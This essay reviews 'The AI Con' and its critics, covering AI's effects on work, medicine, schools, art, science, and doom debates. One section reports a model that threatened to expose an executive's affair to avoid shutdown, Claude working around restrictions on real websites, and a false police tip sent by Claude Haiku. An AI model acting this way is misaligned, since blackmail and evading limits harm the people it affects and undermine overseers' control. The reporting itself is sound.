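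Cases like these also can't show how often a technology fails, because Bender and Hanna picked ones that had gone wrong. Bentham's Bulldog complains that a sober analysis needs comparisons, "not just a catalogue of grievances". Some comparisons now exist for work, medicine and teaching.

### Worse jobs or fewer jobs

Bender and Hanna's slogan about work is that AI won't replace your job but will make it "shittier". In Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with both authors, Hanna says this happens when workers have to babysit a chatbot or work around it, when the extra work moves to someone in a different job, or when a company lays people off and rehires them as gig workers. She describes how Copilot, a coding assistant, proposed a change to Microsoft's .NET software that added a check for an error without fixing the cause. The engineer in charge had to coax it into writing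 tests. Hanna calls this an anecdote, and coding tools have improved so much since May 2025 that it is a poor guide to current ones. For broader support, she cites a Danish study.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They ran surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, each with about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. They then compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. Pay changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1 percent.

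Users reported saving 25 minutes on a day when they used a chatbot. The typical user used one only every third or fourth day, so the savings came to 2.8 percent of working time, or roughly an hour a week. Savings were 6.8 percent for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots and 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools didn't. Chatbots also created new work for 17 percent of users and for 5 percent of people who didn't use them, such as teachers who had to look out for AI-written homework.

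Hanna told Hendrix that the study found either no real increase in productivity or one that came with new tasks. She is roughly right that the gains were small, but the study doesn't show that jobs got worse. The new tasks included drafting, coming up with ideas and checking the machine's output, and nearly half of users said the quality of their work had improved. Users mentioned greater job satisfaction less often than any other benefit, though 30 percent of software developers did mention it. The study does refute the idea that chatbots had already transformed office work by 2024.

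A revised version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, follows pay to the end of 2024 and again finds no average effect. Early-career jobs declined in the exposed occupations, as they had in the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, which makes it hard to attribute the decline to chatbots, at least for those two years.

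The closest thing to direct support for "worse, not fewer" is *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo. Edlich and Slok used records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify the American occupations most exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7 percent, with no detectable change in employment. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, while top earners had no measurable loss. Edlich and Slok suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. But they compare whole occupations, so they can't tell whether the workers whose pay lagged had employers who used AI, a distinction that changed the conclusion in Denmark.

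Newer American figures are a problem for the other half of the slogan. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job ads was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

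The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates also rose, and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic have been shrinking. The report's subtitle in the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* list, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is less cautious. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Bender and Hanna could fairly point out that companies selling AI benefit when people think it can replace staff. That doesn't affect the job counts, but it is a reason to be wary of attributing the gap to AI.

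If AI accounts for even part of the gap, the slogan is wrong about people who never got a first job, because they have no job that could get worse. Raju made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that AI's skill at coding threatened some IT workers. He compared them to the mill workers of Mumbai and Ahmedabad, a relatively privileged group who fell into poverty when the textile mills closed about 40 years ago.

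### Replacing a worker with something worse

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the book contradicts itself about jobs. If AI produces useless slop, he asks, how is it replacing writers?

Bender and Hanna answer this in their first chapter, where they accuse companies of replacing good services with "artificial facsimiles". An employer can gain by replacing a writer with a worse machine if it saves more on wages than it loses from the drop in quality, and much of that loss can fall on readers, patients or students instead. This removes the contradiction, but on this account AI does take people's jobs, and the slogan can only mean that it doesn't do those jobs well. The account also works best where customers can't easily judge the quality or go elsewhere, because a magazine whose readers noticed and left would have to hire its writers back.

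Hollywood's writers worried about this kind of substitution in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days. Hanna calls the strike the best-known case of a union winning contract terms on generative AI. Even if a model couldn't write a good script, a studio might use a bad one and pay someone less to fix it.

Bender and Hanna also argue that AI replaces less labor than it seems to, because much of the labor behind it is hidden. One of their headings is "AI Is Always People". Raju describes moderators who flag a model's toxic output so that the company can train it to respond blandly to harmful requests. The work is emotionally draining, and the workers get no significant share of the profits. Many of the people who do the labeling, rating and filtering behind AI systems are poorly paid and live in poorer countries. Bender and Hanna told Hendrix about several groups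 that try to draw attention to these workers, including a union of African content moderators and the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers investigate their own workplaces.

According to Bentham's Bulldog, the evidence under that heading is that people oversee some self-driving cars, which would show at most that AI is *sometimes* people. He has a point about robotaxis, because a remote operator who occasionally helps a car out of trouble isn't secretly driving it. How much labor the car saves depends on how often the operator has to step in. For language models, "always" is closer to the truth, since they learn from text that people wrote, and developers usually pay people to rate the models' answers. But most of that work happens before anyone uses the product, so it doesn't show that the finished system needs people to run it, though it does raise the question of what those workers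 earned.

### Bail, medicine and schools

Some American states use statistical formulas to advise judges on who can go free before trial. Some child welfare agencies use them to identify children who may be at risk at home, and the resulting scores can contribute to a child being placed in foster care. Raju, who rejects the book's view of chatbots, thinks Bender and Hanna are right to call these products a con. They are opaque, nobody is accountable for their mistakes, and they reproduce bias in their data. For example, a formula that predicts new arrests is built from past ones, so if police arrested Black people more readily in the past, it will rate Black defendants as riskier. Crane adds that heavy policing and breaking up families deepen poverty, which then shows up in the next round of data.

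Judges and social workers are biased too, so whether a formula makes matters worse depends on what it replaces. But a score from a secret formula comes without the reasons a defendant could ask a judge for.

Bender and Hanna are just as hostile to medical and therapy chatbots. Crane mentions a chatbot that encouraged a depressed person to commit suicide. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the book ignores all the good advice chatbots give. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a more systematic test, which Microsoft published in Science in October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases,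 the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

These large differences count heavily against the idea that diagnosis intrinsically requires human judgment. They don't show how MAI-DxO would do in a clinic, because simulated patients don't forget symptoms, refuse tests or get worse while waiting. The physicians were generalists, who might have sent the hardest cases to a specialist. The test also didn't cover therapy, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI. But critics who call medical AI a poor imitation now have to explain why it made the right diagnosis more than twice as often as the physicians on the hardest cases.

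Bender and Hanna also argue that even accurate software eases the pressure to hire people in social services. When governments won't pay for enough staff, a vendor offers software to fill the gap, and those who can afford a human professional keep one while everyone else gets the software. Lawson, who dislikes most of the book, accepts that AI may tempt governments to underfund services. Hanna's example is Los Angeles after the fires of January 2025, where two nonprofits bought a tool called Archistar to speed up building permits. She objects that it bypasses the careful work of city planners, though people waiting to rebuild their homes might give more weight to the delay.

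The argument is weakest where the realistic alternative is no service. Someone who can't get an appointment for months may be better off with a good chatbot today, even if chatbots make the shortage easier for politicians to tolerate. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about budgets rather than a list of chatbot failures.

Bender and Hanna apply the same reasoning to schools. They quote a Wharton professor, whom Lawson identifies as Ethan Mollick, as saying that AI could be education's "biggest equity opportunity". They expect the opposite, with a privileged few using AI alongside attentive teachers while most students sit in overfull classes where software replaces contact with an overworked instructor. As Lawson quotes them, they base this on what "we know from a long history of ed tech". Lawson answers that he doesn't know this at all. He once taught in a crowded middle school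 in one of West Virginia's poorest counties, and he thinks AI would have made him a better teacher, though that is also speculation.

The research on AI in education doesn't justify either side's confidence. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The difference between the two uses fits Bender's remark that teachers don't assign essays "to keep the world's supply of student essays topped up". They assign them to make students think, and a student who hands in a machine's essay skips that. But Crane notes approvingly that Bender and Hanna don't treat students as lazy cheats. They are harder on schools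 that waste money on dubious software for detecting AI writing.

### Art and journalism

Companies trained image generators on billions of pictures and don't share the revenue with the people who made them, even while they try to replace those people. Crane calls this "simple theft". Raju thinks the book should have gone further, because the companies also profit from code, encyclopedia articles and answers on message boards that volunteers wrote for free. This complaint doesn't depend on the parrot argument. If anything, it gets stronger as the models improve, since better imitations compete more effectively with illustrators' work.

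Bender and Hanna also object to synthetic articles and books, which cost almost nothing to produce and crowd out the work of human writers. The clearest figures on the volume of synthetic work come from music. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent.

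These numbers fit Bender and Hanna's picture quite well. Much of this music has no audience, but people can still make money from it through fake plays. So AI output can be close to worthless to listeners and still cause trouble for musicians and the platform. However, the share of streams is small partly because Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. We can't tell from it how much AI music people would listen to if Deezer promoted it like any other music.

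### Science

Bender told Hendrix that text generators help researchers make "paper shaped objects" faster, which adds to the load on already overworked peer reviewers. She is angriest at the suggestion that a language model could write a literature review. Researchers are supposed to read earlier work and argue with it, and a paragraph of citations only records that they did. She blames the software less than the pressure to publish, and wants secure jobs that give academics time to read.

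Bender and Hanna's larger worry is that AI's prestige will narrow science to the questions AI can handle. Hanna recommends a related paper in which Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argue that people who want to automate science misunderstand how it works. Bender and Hanna add that a system trained on past research inherits the researchers' blind spots. Western ecologists, for instance, have only begun to learn that controlled burns keep wildfires in check, which Indigenous communities knew long ago.

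Bentham's Bulldog answers that people could say this about any new method. That is true, and new methods sometimes do have this effect, because researchers pursue funding and quick results. The worry would become a serious objection if someone showed that scientists were giving up good questions because no model could help with them. The example of the burns doesn't show that, because ecologists overlooked the practice for a long time for reasons unrelated to AI.

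Raju objects that Bender and Hanna describe researchers who misuse AI but leave out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which was partly for using AI to predict how proteins fold. The problem had resisted progress for years, and Raju adds that thousands of scientists now use machine learning every day. Bender and Hanna could have included the prize without weakening their argument much. Protein folding is a narrow task with good data, much like the radiology software they approve of, and it even fits their worry that AI narrows science to questions the tools can handle. But the winning method drew on algorithms from language processing, the same line of research that produced the chatbots. That connection, along with the mathematical proofs of 2026, makes it harder to praise the protein software while dismissing the rest as a con.

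## Why the authors reject both AI promise and AI doom, and what they propose

*The AI Con* opens at the United States Capitol, where Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the eighth of a series of forums on AI in late 2023. He began by asking the guests for their p(doom) and p(hope). P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The guests included Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning AI researcher, Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. Estimates ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

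Bender and Hanna think this was the wrong question. They write that such estimates come from fantasy and the notation only makes them look like measurements. They suspect the question appeals to powerful people because it lets them imagine themselves saving humanity while ignoring the people automation is already hurting.

Bender and Hanna are right that nobody had measured anything. But people also have to guess at the chance of nuclear war, which has no long record to count from either, and their guess affects how hard they try to prevent it. A p(doom) expresses how worried someone is, and it would have been useful for a senator to ask what the worry was based on.

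### Two sides of the same coin

In chapter 6, Bender and Hanna extend this complaint to everyone who expects AI to transform the world. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Boosters, who expect AI to bring abundance, and doomers, who fear it will destroy humanity, both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.
2. The evidence for what they predict is thin or absent.
3. Warnings of doom make the companies that build AI look powerful.
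4. The warnings also draw attention away from present harms.
5. So promises and warnings both help the companies sell their products.

The book calls the AI promise and AI doom camps "two sides of the same coin". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote the passage again in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. Bender told KQED that the two camps hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end".

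The difference between AI promise and AI doom matters a great deal, though. People who expect AI to cure cancer want companies to build it faster, while people who expect it to kill everyone usually want them to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the subject in spring 2026, and Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of it in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. In one, Sanders complains that governments have neither paused AI development nor signed a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. He would have little reason to ask for a pause if he thought nobody could stop AI development. Yet Muldowney (2025) had already called his warnings "boosterism" in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*.

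Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to have. Bender and Hanna object that alignment assumes AI's development is inevitable. He answers that a government can plan for bioweapons without assuming their development is inevitable. He also quotes some of Bender and Hanna's reasons for thinking AI isn't inevitable, including that it doesn't help most people and isn't socially desirable. Those could be good reasons to stop AI's development, but undesirable things happen all the time.

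Bender's better argument, which she made to KQED, is that people who say AI is here to stay are trying to take away other people's choice in the matter. That could be true even if the technology works perfectly.

### Citations to the future

When an AI product has problems, its sellers point to what a later version will do, a habit Bender calls "citations to the future". She told KQED that nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will get 50.

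Bender is harshest about the idea that AI will solve climate change and so justify the energy it uses. She told Hendrix that this is "magical thinking", because people already know what to do about the climate and the obstacles are political and social. Hanna conceded that software can help with particular optimization problems in energy work. Bender is probably right about the main obstacle, but cheaper batteries would make the politics easier, and computers can help find them.

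Some citations to the future also come true. Original mathematics by AI was mostly a promise when Bender and Hanna finished writing in 2024, but by October 2026 AI had produced original proofs. In the May 2026 episode, Hanna was just as dismissive of the claim that AI companies were automating their own research, asking what the evidence was and what "automate research" even meant. OpenAI gave one answer in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents are still a long way from designing their own successors, but they can already do some research tasks unaided.

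### Danger without a mind

The book summarizes the doom scenario as machines becoming "sentient" enough to have interests of their own. Bentham's Bulldog objects that an AI system doesn't need consciousness to be dangerous, only the ability to carry out long-term plans.

Bender's own account of AI agents supports him. In the May episode, she described them as text extruding machines that people have "hooked up to other software", so that they take "random actions" in the world. A program like that could wipe a hospital's records without having a mind. Their disagreement is about whether the actions are random or amount to pursuing a goal.

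One of Sanders's guests, the physicist Max Tegmark, described an experiment in which a model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. The model found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and threatened to expose him. Bender replied that Anthropic had done some "interactive fiction" with its model Claude. She has a point, because the experimenters made up the executive and his affair. But a model with access to a real inbox could send a real threat by producing the same text.

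By October 2026 there were cases outside fiction. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

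Bender and colleagues quote the book as saying that the evidence for doom is "thin" or even "nonexistent". "Nonexistent" is now too strong, at least for the first step of the scenario, in which models do things nobody asked them to do. "Thin" is still fair for extinction, which would also require a model that could gain enormous power and keep people from shutting it down. Hanna objects that this way of talking "displaces" accountability from the people who connect models to important systems. She is right that those people owe the Philadelphia police an explanation. But Anthropic still needs to find out why its model ignored a restriction if it wants to prevent another case.

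### Doom as marketing

A company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Bender and Hanna say such talk makes the builders look "godlike", and some events of 2026 fit this well. According to Bender and colleagues, after OpenAI announced that its products had caused a "cyber incident", Sam Altman said the world was already in the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI's progress runs beyond human control.

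The proposal that Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman made on November 30 is harder to classify. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want labs to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The limits would delay OpenAI's own products if they held, but a skeptic could note that the proposal presents superhuman AI as something OpenAI might soon sell, and that the company would help write rules for its rivals. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, the Anthropic cofounder from Schumer's forum, offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity was easy to game.

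The theory that warnings about AI are marketing has the most trouble explaining researchers who resign over the risks or urge others to resign, because marketing doesn't normally involve asking engineers to quit. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October, Bengio published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), in which he admits that he once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

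Bengio has interests of his own. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that his nonprofit, LawZero, received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany to build trustworthy AI. Alarm about other people's AI may help him raise money, but it doesn't help OpenAI sell subscriptions. Hanna told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people. Her example was *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario has two endings, one in which everyone dies. She said he works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024, the year before the scenario came out.

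Bender and Hanna have kept to their position. Their September 2026 newsletter attributes the new wave of fear partly to "yet another 'whistleblower'" and says that policymakers are falling for Big Tech's narrative. In November, the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) accused leading Democrats of getting closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" "grifters". But the newsletter also says that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god, and people who believe that aren't running a ruse. Bender and Hanna can still say that sincere warnings happen to help the sellers, but to show it they would need evidence that the warnings raised sales more than they raised the pressure for regulation. If they count both a chief executive's boast and a resignation letter as marketing, no warning could be evidence against their theory.

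### Attention and the far future

Bender and Hanna's complaint about distraction is partly about their own time. Hughey (2025), in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*, quotes their response to the suggestion that people working on social justice should join forces with AI safety. They say they would constantly have to fight "for the very validity of the issues", which would use up the time they need to work on them. They can reasonably decline an alliance for that reason, but it doesn't show that only one set of harms is real. A model that can get around restrictions is a present problem as well as a future one.

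Bender and Hanna also attack the philosophy behind some of the warnings, longtermism, which holds that shaping the far future is a key moral priority. In *Beyond the Hype*, they call it and related ideologies "eugenicist in their origins and implications". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a similar charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on AI and extinction.

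Bentham's Bulldog says the book's only evidence of eugenicist origins is that Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. He replies that Bender and Hanna's book wouldn't be eugenicist if a eugenicist had invented the word "con". This seems right. The case for longtermism is that the future will contain many people, that they matter, and that we can affect how their lives go. Huxley's opinions have no bearing on whether these claims are true, and anyone who rejects longtermism has to say which of them is false.

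The charge about implications is more serious. In the May episode, Bender mocked the figure of 10^58 future people. If all of them count as much as people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would do more good in expectation than saving everyone now living. Many people would conclude that the reasoning has gone wrong. But their objection would be to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers, and that has little to do with eugenics, which is about who should have children.

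Fear of AI doesn't depend on longtermism. *AISN #81* also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk. A 10 percent risk means more than 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. If his estimate is anywhere near right, the risk matters enormously even to someone who cares only about the present generation. Showing that the estimate is wrong would take an argument about AI, not about longtermism.

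### Questions, ridicule and refusal

Chapter 7 is about what to do instead. Bender's first remedy is a series of questions, which she went through with Hendrix. The buyer first asks what the input and output are, and whether anyone could sensibly get from one to the other. A recording contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photo of a face can't reveal whether someone is a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category. If a product passes that test, the buyer asks whose labor went into it, whether the developers tested it on the buyer's kind of case, who benefits, and what recourse people have if it harms them. Asking these questions takes no technical knowledge, and if the seller can't answer them, the buyer has a reason to say no.

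This is the most useful advice in the book, and people can follow it without believing that AI is a con. Bender told GeekWire that generative AI fails her test, but a hospital that asked how a diagnostic system had performed on cases like its own might decide to buy it.

Bender and Hanna use "ridicule as praxis" to try to break people's habit of being in awe of AI. Bender says that laughing at absurd claims reminds people that they don't have to accept them. It also seems to help people who feel alone in an office that is enthusiastic about AI find each other. But ridicule works equally well on true claims. In the May episode, one of Sanders's panelists, David Krueger, said that AI progress had consistently exceeded expectations, and Bender suggested that he get "citation needed" tattooed on his forehead. Krueger should have given a citation, and he could have found several sources to support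 his claim.

Strategic refusal means declining to use AI products, or to give them data, where one can. The person refusing gets some of the benefit. Bender told KQED that someone who searches the web with a medical question sees which answer comes from a hospital and which from a forum, and may meet people with the same illness on the forum. A chatbot's single answer removes that context. But one person's refusal hardly affects a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the authors emphasize acting together.

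Hanna told GeekWire that some union contracts, like the one Hollywood's writers won, require employers to tell workers about synthetic media and let workers refuse to use it. She mentioned National Nurses United as another union with such terms. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *My Tech Workers Have Unionized* (2026), Bender and Hanna discussed organizing within the tech industry. But Hanna admits that few American workers belong to a union.

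Data rights can reach some of the others. Hanna told Hendrix that gig workers in California have had some success using the state's privacy law against their employers, and she recalled a British case where someone used data protection law to resist surveillance at work. Bender and Hanna also want regulation that forces companies to disclose how their systems work and gives people a quick way to correct an automated decision. These demands overlap with those of people they call doomers. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the signatories of an October 2026 open letter want AI breaches made public. A disclosure law would serve both groups.

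### The votes and the school bans

In November 2026, many Americans voted against AI's infrastructure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, nearly all of which went against data centers. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

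This looks like the collective refusal that Bender and Hanna recommend, and it is good evidence that data centers aren't inevitable in any particular town. But opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A voter who admires ChatGPT could still object to paying more for electricity, so we can't tell much from the results about whether people think AI is a con. There is also no evidence that the book influenced them.

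Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) reports that New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Bender and Hanna were pleased, and listed New York's ban as a "palate cleanser" in the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). These bans differ from strategic refusal because officials made the choice for the students. They also treat every use alike, whereas someone asking Bender's questions might distinguish a program that explains algebra from one that does the homework.

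### When the bubble bursts

Bender and Hanna wrote in late 2024 that they seemed to be near the height of an AI hype bubble. In the last chapter, as quoted by Hughey, they predict that "this bubble will burst, with luck sooner rather than later", but they give no date.

Hanna told KQED in 2025 that tech companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, while OpenAI's revenue was perhaps $10 billion a year. Defenders of this spending compare the data centers to railroads, which had to be built before anyone could run trains on them. She answered that people were already using the product and many companies saw little value in it. By May 2026 she was saying that AI investments make up 75 percent of the world economy. That figure is far too high, but the gap between spending and revenue was a fair concern.

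Investors have been more optimistic. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, 2026, and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) that they were about 45 percent above it by December 4. The reported stagnation in OpenAI's growth rate is the kind of sign Hanna was looking for, though a company can still be growing fast when its growth rate stops rising.

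None of this settles whether the authors were right about hype. A share price reflects what buyers will pay today for a claim on future profits. Hype that played on investors' fear of missing out would raise the price, and so would a product that works. A crash wouldn't settle the question either. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com bubble, but the company went on to dominate online shopping. Cigarette makers, by contrast, have made money for generations from a product that harms its customers. Better evidence would be whether customers who have measured what AI does for them keep paying, and whether they pay enough to cover the data centers.
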